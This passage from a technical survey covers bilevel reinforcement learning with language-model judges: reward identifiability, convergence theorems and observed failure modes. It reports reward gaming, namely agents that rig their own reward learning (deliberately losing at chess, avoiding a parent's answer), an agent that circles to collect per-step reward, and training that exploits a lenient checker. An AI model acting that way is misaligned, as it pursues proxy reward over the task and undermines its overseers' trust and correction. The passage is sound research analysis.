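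The missing information matters most when the agent moves to a new environment. In the floor example, the two rewards were equivalent because dry and wet were equally likely. In a building where the same step leads to dry floor only 10% of the time, the uniform reward still has an expected value of 5, but the other has an expected value of 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that data about policies can leave the reward practically unconstrained wherever the new environment behaves differently. Comparisons of individual trajectories constrain the reward more if the noise has the Bradley–Terry form, but they still don't determine the reward for transitions that cannot occur in training.

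These theorems do not cover real language-model judges, but the mouse maze experiment fits the same pattern, because two goals that matched in training no longer matched after the cheese was moved.

### When the agent influences what it learns

So far the data have come from a source that the agent does not control. But in many two-level schemes, the judge's assessment of the agent's own behaviour changes the reward. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) ask when an agent can benefit from steering this process. Their agent learns a reward function while acting in a single run, and at the end it calculates its total reward using whichever function it has learned.

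A learning process assigns a probability to each reward function R after each complete history of actions and observations. It is **uninfluenceable** if the reward depends only on facts about the environment, and the agent's actions affect only how much it finds out about those facts. With μ for a possible environment, this means

```
P(R | history)  =  Σ_μ  P(R | μ) · P(μ | history)
```

The process is **unriggable** if the expected learned reward function, starting from any point in the history, is the same for every policy. Otherwise it is **riggable**, and the agent can shift this expected function towards one that is easier to earn reward from.

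Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an agent can still manipulate some unriggable processes. In one example, a coin flip before a chess game decides whether the agent plays White or Black, and the agent is rewarded if its side wins. Before the flip, the agent can reverse the reward so that it earns 1 when its opponent wins. It is still equally likely to be rewarded for a White win or for a Black win, so the average reward function is unchanged. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent reverses the reward.

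Armstrong and colleagues prove that any unriggable process has the same expected reward functions as some uninfluenceable process defined over a larger set of environments. The best policy for an unriggable process also never sacrifices reward with certainty, meaning that it is never sure to do worse than another policy under every reward function the process could learn. A riggable process may not lead to such a sacrifice as it stands, but Armstrong and colleagues prove that every riggable process would do so under some relabelling of its reward functions.

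### Asking a parent

One experiment tested these ideas with Q-learning on a four-by-three grid. The agent plays a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and the first answer settles its reward. The banker reward gives 10 for collecting money, and the doctor reward gives 1 for collecting a stethoscope. Each step subtracts 0.1. The father is one square away and the mother is two. An agent that asks neither parent gets the average of the two rewards.

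In the experiment, the mother's answer counts as correct. The standard agent uses the first answer it gets, while a "counterfactual" agent always uses the answer the mother would give.

| Parents' answers | Type of learning | What the standard agent does | Its own estimate of its return | Return by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Riggable | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
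| Both doctor | Riggable | Avoids asking and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent, each equally likely | Unriggable but influenceable | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Always the same, each equally likely | Uninfluenceable | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the agent has learned that the mother always says "banker", but it still goes to ask her because only her answer switches its reward. Going straight to the money would have been better under both rewards, so the trip is certain to lose reward. In the second row, asking would commit the agent to the doctor reward, which yields less, so it doesn't ask.

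The counterfactual agent illustrates the proposed remedy. The designer chooses a default policy, here walking to the mother, and defines the correct reward as the one the process would have learned under that policy. The agent can act to find out what that reward is, but cannot change it. Armstrong and colleagues compare the reward to a message that someone would have put in an envelope if the agent had never been switched on. The agent can put its own message in the envelope, but that doesn't change what the other person would have written.

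This remedy requires a good estimate of what would have happened under the default policy, and the designer has to define terms such as "asking" and "parent" precisely. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Avoiding manipulation therefore makes it harder to correct mistakes later.

### Do language-model judges meet the conditions?

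Armstrong and colleagues do not discuss language-model judges, so applying their definitions to the schemes in this field is an inference.

Motif appears to be uninfluenceable, because Llama 2's preferences fixed the message reward before the agent began training, but that did not make the reward correct.

ONI-retrieval is riggable in the formal sense, because a caption gets a reward of 0 until it is labelled, and the agent's behaviour affects which captions are labelled. Suppose a caption has a 30% chance of being labelled helpful. The caption's expected reward is 0.3 if the agent encounters it and the language model labels it, but 0 if the agent never encounters it. This is probably a mild problem, since the agent can't choose which label the caption gets.

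Bayesian updating, which self-alignment uses, is unriggable if the assumed error rates are right. Suppose two candidate rewards, X and Y, are equally likely. A judge says "X" 80% of the time when X is correct and 20% of the time when Y is. The probability of X becomes 0.8 if the judge says "X" and 0.2 if it says "Y". Both answers are equally likely, so the average probability of X is still 0.5, and the agent can't expect to gain anything by asking.

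Now suppose the agent can behave in a way that makes the judge say "X" 90% of the time when X is correct and 60% of the time when Y is. The judge then says "X" 75% of the time overall. If the update still assumes the old error rates, the average probability of X becomes

```
0.75 · 0.8  +  0.25 · 0.2  =  0.65
```

With the correct error rates, the average would have stayed at 0.5. The process is therefore riggable when the agent can trigger a consistent bias that the update ignores. Self-alignment also departs from full Bayesian updating because it keeps only one setting of the parameters, so the reward it learns on average probably depends on the policy's behaviour.

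The clearest case is the DPP version of SAIL, where the policy generates both the responses and their new labels, so changing the policy directly changes the preferences used as evidence about the reward.

When the upper level measures primary return, the shaped reward also depends on how the agent behaves, but it is only a training aid. The agent's influence matters only if it extends to the primary reward, and a fixed success check prevents that unless the agent can tamper with the check.

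An agent may have no incentive to rig a riggable process. The agent in the experiment with the parents learned how its actions changed its later reward. In Motif, ONI and self-alignment, however, the lower level holds the current reward fixed during each policy update, so it doesn't directly reinforce an action for making the next reward easier to earn. The incentive becomes stronger if the training signal also counts the policy's effect on future reward updates.

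A practical version of the counterfactual remedy would fix the judge, the prompt and a set of trajectories from a default policy before training. However, a weak default policy may never reach the situations that a stronger agent will face, so the comparisons would leave the reward in those situations undetermined. Collecting new comparisons from the current policy fills these gaps, but it also lets the agent's behaviour influence the reward again.

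## What do the convergence results guarantee?

Even if the judge's answers identify the intended reward, the upper level still has to find good reward parameters by following estimated gradients. Several papers since 2024 prove that this search makes progress. Most of their theorems show that, after enough updates, the hypergradient is close to zero, so the reward parameters are near a stationary point. This doesn't guarantee that the resulting reward is good, and the theorems' assumptions often fail for large neural networks.

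### Why the upper level can get stuck

Gradient ascent reliably finds the best setting when the objective is concave, like a single hill, but the upper-level objective usually isn't concave. Suppose an agent chooses one of three boxes at positions 1, 2 and 3, with primary rewards of 0.6, 0 and 1. The learned reward for a box is minus its squared distance from a marker at position φ, and the upper level can only move the marker. The agent uses the same softmax policy as in the two-action problem, with a temperature of 0.5.

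| Marker position φ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected primary return | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

If the marker starts at 1.5, a small step to the right lowers the return, because the agent picks the empty middle box more often. The upper level therefore moves the marker left and never reaches the box worth 1, so the return approaches 0.6.

Each update to the reward function also changes the policy, so episodes from the old policy poorly predict what the new reward will achieve.

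### Ties, and what entropy does to them

In the two-action problem, the right action has a shaped reward of 1 and the wrong action 2w. At a weight of 0.5 they are equal, so every policy is optimal under the shaped reward. The primary return could be anything from 0 to 1, and the upper-level objective has no definite value. Rewarding entropy removes the tie:

| Temperature | Primary return at w = 0 | Primary return at w = 0.5 | Slope at w = 0.5 |
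|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no entropy reward) | 1 | Anything from 0 to 1 | None |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.5 | −50 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.5 | −5 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.5 | −1 |

*Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF* (Shen, Yang and Chen, 2024) proves that, with finitely many states and actions, any positive temperature makes the best policy unique. However, a positive temperature also changes the problem. At a temperature of 0.5, the agent errs 12% of the time even when the weight on the bad hint is 0. A lower temperature reduces this error rate but makes the objective steeper at the tie and flatter elsewhere, which is harder for a gradient method to handle.

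Zeng and colleagues' Hessian-free algorithm breaks ties by choosing the most random of the best policies, which gives a return of 0.5 at the tie. The objective is then defined everywhere, but it still drops abruptly from 1 to 0 around that point.

They also compared fixed temperatures with one that fell gradually. In this test, the upper level set the position of an agent's goal on a ten-by-ten grid. Its objective penalised moving the goal away from the centre and favoured policies that moved down and right. The grid was small enough to calculate this objective exactly. A fixed temperature, whether large or small, gave a worse final solution than the falling one.

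A small change to the task doesn't remove the tie. If the right action were worth 1.02, the tie would move to a weight of 0.51. *On the Nature of Regularity Assumptions in Bilevel Optimization with Constrained Lower-level Problem* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general result for lower-level problems with inequality constraints. For some problems, no sufficiently small change makes the usual regularity conditions hold at every upper-level setting. A small random change does make them hold at almost every setting, but the hypergradient formulas remain numerically unstable throughout a neighbourhood of each exception.

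### PARL: implicit differentiation with exact derivatives

*PARL* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2024) studies rewards learned from preferences. A new reward changes the policy, which changes the trajectories that the judge compares. Earlier methods ignored this effect when fitting the reward to a batch of comparisons, but PARL's hypergradient includes it. PARL uses the same implicit differentiation as BARFI, with the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives.

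The algorithm alternates between several policy-gradient updates and one reward update. After T reward updates, the average squared hypergradient is at most a constant divided by T.

The theorem assumes that each reward has a single best policy, that the Hessian is invertible, and that the lower level satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition:

```
½ · (size of gradient)²  ≥  μ · (shortfall from the best return),   for some fixed μ > 0
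```

Under this condition, policy training can stall only at a best policy. Chakraborty and colleagues write that common forms of policy satisfy it. Zeng and colleagues disagree, and Shen and colleagues know of no proof that it holds with a single μ for all policies. The two-action problem supports the critics. Suppose the weight is 0, there is no entropy reward, and the agent picks the right action once in 22,000 tries. Its shortfall is almost 1, but its gradient is only about 0.00005, so μ could be at most about one billionth. If the agent picked the right action even less often, μ would have to be smaller still. The condition can hold only if something keeps every action's probability above a fixed minimum.

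The proof also assumes exact gradients and second derivatives. Chakraborty and colleagues call their result a sample-complexity bound, but T is the number of reward updates and does not include the samples needed to estimate those derivatives.

### Penalties instead of second derivatives

Shen and colleagues avoid the Hessian by letting the policy deviate slightly from the best one and charging for the deviation:

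```
minimise over φ and θ:   f(φ, θ)  +  λ · [ best shaped return under r_φ  −  shaped return of policy θ ]
```

Reward shaping is one of their applications, with f equal to minus the return in the original task. The derivative of the penalty with respect to φ is

```
λ · ( E_best[ Σ γ^t ∇r_φ ]  −  E_compromise[ Σ γ^t ∇r_φ ] )
```

where the first average follows the best policy for the shaped reward and the second follows the compromise policy θ. A descent step therefore raises the reward for what the compromise policy does and lowers it for what the reward's own best policy does.

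This gives the right answer in the two-action problem. At a weight of 1 and a temperature of 0.5, the best policy for the shaped reward picks the right action with probability 0.1192. With λ at 100, the compromise policy picks it with probability 0.1213. The shaped reward's derivative with respect to w is 0 for the right action and 2 for the wrong one, so its averages under the two policies differ by about 0.0042. Multiplying by 100 gives 0.42, the size of the hypergradient found earlier. With λ at 10, the estimate is 0.45. The method needs only first derivatives, but it multiplies a tiny difference between two policies by a large λ, which also amplifies any sampling noise.

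The penalty weight λ must be large to keep the policy close to the best one. If f lies between −1 and 0 and the policy's shaped return is allowed to fall short of the best by up to 0.01, the bound requires a λ of 200. To reach accuracy ε, the algorithm needs on the order of λ/ε iterations, multiplied by a logarithmic factor for solving the lower-level problem each time. An alternative penalty, based on the policy's choice in each state, allows a smaller λ.

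The algorithm of Zeng and colleagues uses the same kind of penalty but updates the reward without first solving the lower level. Each step updates the reward, both policies and an estimate of each policy's value, with the smallest step size for the reward. λ grows and the temperature falls towards zero as the algorithm runs. Zeng and colleagues prove that the smallest expected squared hypergradient among the first k steps shrinks at least as fast as k^(−1/10), up to logarithmic factors. They describe this as the first such proof for the problem without entropy. With a fixed temperature, the rate improves to k^(−1/3), but the theorem then applies to the problem with entropy, not the original one.

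The proof assumes that the Hessian is invertible at every policy and every temperature. The softmax tables in the analysis never satisfy this assumption as stated, because adding the same constant to all the action scores in a state leaves the policy unchanged, so the Hessian is always zero in that direction. Removing the redundant parameter and requiring invertibility only at the best policy would be more reasonable. In the two-action problem, though, the Hessian at the best policy still goes to zero as the temperature does, so the theorem doesn't cover the abrupt drop that makes the original problem difficult.

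### Using the formula for the best policy

Yang, Gao and Yuan (2025), in *Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via the Development of Hyper-gradient without Lower-Level Convexity*, avoid both the Hessian and the penalty. With an entropy reward, the best policy picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q*/τ), where Q* is the action's value and τ the temperature. Differentiating this formula gives

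```
∇_φ log π*(a | s)  =  (1/τ) · [ ∇_φ Q*(s, a)  −  ∇_φ V*(s) ]
```

where V* is the value of the state. A change in the reward makes an action more likely if it raises that action's value by more than it raises the state's value. Both derivatives are expected discounted sums of the reward's own derivatives, so the software can estimate them by running the policy.

In the two-action problem at a weight of 1, the right action's value doesn't depend on w. The state's value has a derivative of 2 × 0.88 = 1.76, so the log-probability of the right action has a derivative of −1.76/0.5 = −3.52. Multiplying this by that action's probability of 0.119 gives the same hypergradient of −0.42.

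Their reward-shaping version trains the policy on r_φ and evaluates it on the original task, which may have its own discount factor and transition rules. The analysis covers finite states and actions and doesn't assume the PL condition. If the algorithm can compute expectations exactly, the average squared hypergradient falls below ε after on the order of 1/ε reward updates. If it estimates them from samples, it needs on the order of ε^(−1.5) updates and ε^(−3.5) samples, ignoring logarithmic factors. Yang and colleagues say this was the first sample-complexity result for bi-level reinforcement learning.

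Later work has reduced the sample requirement. *On The Sample Complexity Bounds In Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reached ε^(−3) with a penalty method that also covers continuous states and actions. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal, July 2026) reached ε^(−2). In the penalty method, reducing the bias of the gradient estimate increases its noise, as with the larger λ above. The hypergradient method avoids this trade-off by using the formula for the best policy.

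Saxena and colleagues' analysis allows for a policy network that can't represent the ideal softmax policy exactly. The bound therefore includes two errors that more samples don't remove, one from this mismatch and one from inaccurate value estimates. They drop an earlier PL assumption that involved the upper-level objective but keep the one for the lower level. They also assume that the chosen best policy changes smoothly with the reward. They acknowledge that the policy could otherwise jump or split into several branches, and the hypergradient would have no clear meaning.

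### What the rates mean

In these results, ε is usually a threshold for the squared hypergradient. Halving the hypergradient means dividing ε by four, so each order translates into a cost:

| Result | What the rate counts | Order | Extra cost of halving the hypergradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARL | Reward updates with exact derivatives | ε^(−1) | 4 times |
| Yang and colleagues, exact expectations | Reward updates | ε^(−1) | 4 times |
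| Yang and colleagues, estimated | Samples | ε^(−3.5) | 128 times |
| *On The Sample Complexity Bounds In Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* | Samples | ε^(−3) | 64 times |
| Saxena and colleagues | Samples | ε^(−2), above a permanent error | 16 times |
| Zeng and colleagues, fixed temperature | Samples | ε^(−3) | 64 times |
| Zeng and colleagues, original problem | Samples | ε^(−10) | About a million times |

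The penalty method of Shen and colleagues isn't in the table because the number of iterations it needs also depends on λ. At a fixed λ, it needs about four times as many iterations when ε is divided by four.

The orders leave out constants, so a designer can't use them to predict how long a particular run will take. If the constant for the original problem were 1, bringing the squared hypergradient below 0.1 would take ten billion samples, five times the length of ONI's NetHack runs. Bringing it below 0.01 would take 10²⁰. These are worst-case bounds, and an algorithm can need far fewer samples on an easy problem.

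A small hypergradient can also accompany a very poor reward. In the two-action problem with a temperature of 0.1 and a weight of 1, the agent almost always chooses the wrong action, but the squared hypergradient is only 0.0000008. An algorithm that stops when this value is below 0.000001 would accept the reward without updating it.

The theorems also bound the average over all updates or the best single update. The designer will probably keep the last reward, which could be worse, and can't easily identify the best one because the true hypergradient is unknown.

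### Do the assumptions hold with language models?

Some of the assumptions behind the convergence results do hold for language models. If the shaped reward is the primary reward plus w times a fixed language-model score, it changes smoothly with w, however wrong the score is. Fine-tuning a language model usually includes a KL penalty, which, like entropy, can make the best policy unique. Shen and colleagues allow for such a penalty and show that a one-step version of their preference problem leads to an objective much like DPO's.

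Other assumptions fit less well. A table with one row per state is impossible when each state is a different text. The Hessian of a large network is unlikely to be safely invertible, which is also a problem for BARFI. The proofs also require the lower level to get close to an optimal policy or track one closely, and stopping early adds error to the hypergradient. ONI's reward network keeps changing as new labels arrive, so the upper-level problem would change during training. When a language model rewrites reward code, as in Eureka, there is no φ to differentiate with respect to, so these theorems don't apply.

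If the judge is a language model, its verdicts define the objective in the theorems. Zeng and colleagues assume unbiased samples of the upper-level gradient, but a judge's consistent preference for long answers wouldn't violate this assumption, because the preference would be part of the objective and the guarantee would apply to that biased objective. If the developer changed the judge's prompt halfway through training, the objective would change too, and the guarantee would no longer cover the whole run.

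### What the experiments test

None of the main experiments in these papers used a language model to supply the auxiliary reward or act as the judge. Chakraborty and colleagues tested PARL on a simulated walking robot and two robot-arm tasks, opening a door and pressing a button. A simulated teacher compared trajectories by their true reward, with some mistakes added deliberately. Averaged over five runs, PARL's performance came close to that of an agent trained on the true reward, and it needed up to 63% fewer samples than earlier preference-based methods. These results support including the policy's effect on the comparisons, but they don't test the 1/T convergence rate.

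Yang and colleagues compared SoBiRL, a version of their method that samples from the environment, with three other bi-level methods on Atari games and simulated robots. DRLHF is the standard approach of alternating between reward and policy training, and PBRL is the penalty method of Shen and colleagues. Each bi-level method received 3,000 pairs of trajectories, while SAC trained on the true reward. These are selected average scores over five runs:

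| Task | SoBiRL | DRLHF | PBRL | SAC with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 8,460 | 6,125 | 6,798 | 9,780 |
| Seaquest | 747 | 562 | 651 | 891 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,284 | 3,467 | 4,023 | 5,770 |
| Walker2d | 2,996 | 2,389 | 2,258 | 4,553 |
| Hopper | 2,812 | 2,456 | 2,799 | 2,208 |

SoBiRL beat both of these bi-level methods on every task, although the gap on Hopper was tiny and the BeamRider scores varied widely between runs. SAC clearly outperformed SoBiRL on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, although Yang and colleagues describe the two as on a par.

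On BeamRider, DRLHF's reward predicted about 85% of the preferences correctly, while SoBiRL's predicted about 54%, barely better than chance. Yang and colleagues suggest that the hypergradient also explores rewards that lead to better policies. That may be right, but the upper level was meant to improve agreement with the preferences, so SoBiRL's better game score isn't evidence that the algorithm came close to the best setting for its objective.

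The experiment closest to language-model training comes from Zeng and colleagues, who trained a small four-layer model to write cheerful tweets. A rule-based sentiment analyser chose the preferred tweet in each pair, and another small network learned the reward. Their algorithm produced more positive tweets than standard RLHF. It also beat a method that alternated between reward and policy updates but ignored how a new reward would change the policy. For simplicity, they set the temperature to zero, so the experiment didn't include the gradual cooling that their main theorem depends on. Because the upper-level objective was hard to calculate, they reported the analyser's sentiment scores instead.

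## How do these schemes fail, and what has been tried against it?

The convergence theorems assume that the upper level gets informative gradient samples, the lower level trains for long enough, and the objective stays fixed. Real training runs often break these assumptions, and a run that satisfies them can still optimise the wrong objective. Ties at the lower level and agents that steer their own reward learning are known mainly from theory and small examples. Researchers have observed the failures below in larger experiments.

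### No successes to learn from

Suppose the primary reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, an episode succeeds with probability 0.001, and the upper level measures primary return over 500 episodes. The chance that none succeeds is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 0.61. In that case every return is 0, and so is the sampled hypergradient, whatever the auxiliary reward was. It takes about 3,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of at least one success. If a better weight would double the success rate to 0.002, it takes about 12,000 episodes with each weight for the difference to reach twice its standard error.

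A hypergradient near zero can also mean that the reward is already good. Counting the successes tells the two cases apart.

On some tasks, the agent almost never succeeds, even when the designer tries several kinds of auxiliary reward. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* includes a grid task in which the agent must move a ball, fetch a key, open a door and pick up a box. Success stayed below 1% whether the agent had no auxiliary reward, a novelty bonus, a hand-written reward or either of two kinds of language-model reward, so an upper level would have had almost no successes to use in comparing rewards.

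In other tasks, the hint itself supplies the missing successes. *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Keddouri, Houhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a foraging game in which three agents can collect food only if enough of them load it at once. Without shaping, the agents succeeded in 0.1% of episodes after 100,000 episodes of training. With potentials weighted by a language model, they succeeded in at least 94%. People had designed the features behind those potentials, and the researchers acknowledge that fixed, hand-set weights might have worked equally well. The result is still a reason to start with the hint switched on, because with an initial weight of 0 the upper level may have no successes to compare.

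*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation of why intermediate rewards help so much. Without any reward, updates to the policy's parameters resemble a random walk, and the time a random walk takes grows roughly with the square of the distance it covers. If subgoals divide the route into four equal parts, each part takes about a sixteenth of the original time, so the whole route takes about a quarter. The argument assumes that the subgoals lie along a path through parameter space, which is hard to check for a neural network.

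*Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments* (2026) separates exploration from the task by training a different exploratory policy on each of several intrinsic rewards. The algorithm then computes how each policy should change to earn more task reward, and passes those gradients back to a base policy. The algorithm still needs at least one exploratory policy to find the task reward.

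### A flawed standard

The upper level corrects the auxiliary reward towards the primary one, so any flaw in the primary reward remains. Yang and colleagues, who developed SoBiRL, give "partially incorrect" task rewards as one reason for reward shaping, but they still use the original task reward as the upper-level standard. Motif's hallucinated oracles would still count as successes under such a standard.

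The best measurements of this problem come from language models trained on answers that a program or another model checks. These studies have no upper level, but the checker supplies the primary reward. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes a checker by the share of wrong answers it accepts, ρ⁺, and the share of correct answers it rejects, ρ⁻. If errors depend only on whether the answer is correct, then

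```
average reward for a correct answer:   1 − ρ⁻
average reward for a wrong answer:     ρ⁺
gap between them:                      1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻
```

With ρ⁺ at 10% and ρ⁻ at 20%, the gap shrinks from 1 to 0.7. Training still favours correct answers, and would favour wrong ones only if the two rates added up to more than 100%. Experiments with random errors are consistent with this. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, added noise to the rewards of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model learning to program. The model's late validation scores stayed within 1 percentage point of those from noise-free training with up to 20% noise, and within about 2 points at 30%.

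Checker errors that follow a pattern do more damage, because training can make them more frequent. Suppose a model gives 50% correct answers, 45% wrong answers that the checker rejects and 5% wrong answers that it accepts. The checker accepts every correct answer and one in ten wrong ones, so the gap between the two acceptance rates is 0.9. Training removes the rejected answers but doesn't favour correct answers over the wrong ones that the checker accepts. The model might end up with 91% correct and 9% wrong answers, and the gap would fall to 0 because the checker accepts all the wrong answers that remain.

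*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) observed this with checkers that wrongly accepted numbers close to the right answer. During training, the share of wrong answers accepted rose to nearly 100%. The researchers then halved the range of accepted errors and put it entirely on one side of the right answer. This checker made fewer errors at the start, but training went worse, apparently because the one-sided reward pushed the model to over- or underestimate. A checker's average error rate before training is therefore a poor guide to how much it will harm training.

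When a standard is being exploited, primary return keeps rising while a separate trusted measure stalls or falls. *Multilingual Verifier Bias in RLVR* (2026) points out that measuring exploitation requires such a reference. It also gives a reason to break the results down by language. Exact-match checkers rarely accept a wrong answer, but they reject correct answers at different rates in different languages, which an overall error rate hides.

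When the error rates are known, the designer can correct the reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) proposes a "backward" correction that makes the policy gradient unbiased. For constant rates, the corrected reward is

```
( observed reward − ρ⁺ )  /  ( 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻ )
```

With the rates above, an accepted answer gets a reward of 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.14, so the average reward is 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. The method also helped in tests where the error rates varied. It fails when training has fully exploited the checker, because the denominator is then 0.

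A standard can also be unsuitable for the task. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* uses a rule that flags a generated reward as probably exploited if the average shaped reward exceeds 0.5 while fewer than 20% of episodes succeed. Two simulated running tasks had no success event, so the success rate was always 0 and the warning appeared after every trial run. Claude Haiku 4.5, the language model writing the reward, responded by removing useful terms. On the one-legged Hopper, the final return was 525, compared with 882 for an agent trained without shaping for the same number of episodes. A rule based on the trend in returns stopped the false warnings but did not reliably improve results.

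### Stopping the lower level too soon

If the upper level scores a reward after a few policy updates, it favours rewards that help soon. Suppose that hint A leads quickly to a mediocre policy and hint B leads slowly to a good one:

| Policy updates before scoring | 10 | 33 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate with hint A | 33% | 48% | 50% |
| Success rate with hint B | 18% | 49% | 87% |

An upper level that accounts for the next 10 updates wrongly selects hint A. BiPaRS's meta-gradient covers one update and BARFI's truncated series covers about six, so both methods could make the same mistake.

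The problem is well known in the automatic tuning of neural-network training, where researchers call it short-horizon bias. In *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) had an upper level choose learning rates by their effect over a limited number of steps. Even with 100 steps, it chose rates that were too small by several orders of magnitude. A small learning rate quickly reduces random fluctuations, which looks like progress, but it slows improvement over thousands of steps.

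Looking further ahead does not always help. In reinforcement learning, *An Investigation of the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Meta-Gradients* (2022) found that lengthening the window reduced the bias of the estimated gradient but increased its variance. *Scalable One-Pass Optimisation of High-Dimensional Weight-Update Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation* (2021) shortened training to 200 or 1,000 steps so that it could differentiate through the whole run. Differentiating through the whole run improved final performance substantially on small tabular datasets but made little difference on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. The paper suggests that on harder problems the upper level gets stuck in local optima anyway.

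None of these three studies involved language models. More recent evidence comes from *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, where Claude Haiku revised its reward programs after short trial runs:

| Task | 300-episode trials | 500-episode trials | 800-episode trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key and door, 8×8 grid | 67% | 100% | 98% |
| Key in a corridor | 49% | 40% | 100% |

Each figure is a final success rate averaged over only three runs. On the first task, one of the three runs with 300-episode trials failed completely. The corridor result suggests that 500 episodes, the study's default, may still be too few on a hard task.

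A designer can check for this bias by training several candidate rewards to completion and comparing the final ranking with the early one. If the order changes, the trial runs are too short. Starting each round from the previous policy, as BARFI does, reduces the work per round but doesn't extend the period of training over which the upper level evaluates a reward.

### Rewards that change during training

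Many reinforcement learners store past steps in a replay buffer and train on them repeatedly. If the auxiliary reward changes, the stored rewards become outdated. With potential-based shaping, the rewards for entering and leaving a state then no longer cancel, and the learner may keep training on the mismatched rewards long after the change.

Keddouri and colleagues tested this in July 2026 with teams of three agents. A small language model, the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, turned an operator's instruction into five weights for hand-written features, such as how well the team covered its targets and whether agents were about to collide. The weighted sum of these features was the potential. The agents learned with QMIX, which combines their separate value estimates into one for the team. The buffer held 5,000 episodes.

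In one condition, the researchers asked the language model for new weights before every episode. They compared this with two remedies: freezing the weights within each phase of training, and moving only 20% of the way towards the new weights each time.

| Task | No shaping | New weights every episode | Frozen within phases | Smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covering three landmarks | 74.4% | 15.2% | 84.1% | 86.7% |
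| Foraging | 0.1% | 95.0% | 94.4% | 95.9% |
| Three-against-three battle | 98.8% | 96.4% | 99.8% | 99.9% |

These are success or win rates averaged over five runs. Keddouri and colleagues conclude that the harm depends on how well the agents do without shaping. When agents almost never succeed, even an unstable hint helps. When they are fairly competent, constant changes can destroy what they have learned, and when they are nearly perfect, shaping has little to add. The researchers call this a hypothesis because they tested only one task for each case. The tasks also differ in other ways, such as how often they give rewards.

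The cause of the collapse on the landmark task is uncertain. The shaping didn't simply outweigh the task reward, since it was only about 5% as large. The researchers list outdated stored rewards, a target that moves too fast to learn, the broken cancellation and unstable value estimates as possible causes, but they didn't measure these separately. When they replaced QMIX with VDN, which just adds up the agents' value estimates, changing the weights every episode gave 75.2% success, against 80.0% with no shaping. The difference is small given the variation between runs, so the severity of the collapse seems to depend heavily on the learning algorithm.

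Recomputing every stored reward whenever the weights change, as Müller and Kudenko's software does, would directly test whether outdated rewards cause the collapse. If the collapse continued, outdated rewards could not be its main cause. The five features are fixed, so the buffer would only need to keep their values for each state. Keddouri and colleagues did not run this test.

Their other evidence is also hard to interpret. They took a trained policy with 80% success, fixed the reward weights to suit one new instruction, and trained for another 5,000 episodes. With each of three instructions, success fell to 0.5% or less. They attribute this to the late change of reward, but the phased schedule also changed weights abruptly and did well. They report no run that continued with the old weights, so restarting the training may have caused the drop.

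*LLM-ALSO* (2026), another multi-agent method, restricts changes in the reward to one fixed family of potentials. Its language model sets the weights to suit the stage of training, with more emphasis on exploring early and on completing the task later. The method also switches shaping off during evaluation, so a change in the weights can't inflate the reported score. According to Bahrpeyma's review, how fast a reward can safely change is still an open question.

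### Errors in generated reward programs

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* identifies two common errors in failed reward programs written by Claude Haiku. One is "reward flooding", in which small rewards at every step add up to more than the reward for completing the task. In the key-and-door task, one program gave 0.02 for each step forward, and the agent walked in circles to collect it, succeeding about 5% of the time. The other is getting details of the environment wrong, for instance by using the wrong number for an action or reading a variable that doesn't exist. Occasionally the rewards were too small to have any effect.

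High shaped reward with low success indicates flooding, while low values of both suggest the reward is too weak. The study's remedy is to run a 500-episode trial, give the language model the results with a diagnosis, and ask for a corrected program, up to three times. A PPO agent then trains on the final program for 3,000 episodes. The table compares the method's average success over ten runs with that of several simpler procedures.

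| Procedure | Key and door, 8×8 | Key in a corridor |
|---|---|---|
| No shaping | 2.3% | 11.7% |
| One program, no revision | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| Best of three programs | 92.3% | 60.1% |
| Revision with results only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Revision with results and a general list of errors | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Revision with results, list and diagnosis | 97.6% | 86.7% |

A general list of common errors, which didn't indicate which one had occurred, accounted for most of the improvement over revision with results alone. The specific diagnosis improved results slightly more, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The exploitation warning was also sometimes wrong. In a smaller test with three runs, removing it raised success on the corridor task from 71% to 100%.

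In a stricter comparison, the first prompt included the list and a full description of the environment. Revision then changed performance by between −6 and +16 percentage points across two tasks and three models (Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro), and none of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. All the programs used the environment's variables and actions correctly. A complete first prompt therefore seems to be the easiest remedy.

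Trying several programs is also worthwhile. When the researchers trained agents on every combination of five programs and five random seeds, they attributed about 96% of the variation on the key-and-door task to the choice of program. On a task with a lava hazard, though, agents trained without shaping succeeded 64% of the time, compared with 38% for agents trained with unrevised programs and 54% for those trained with revised ones.

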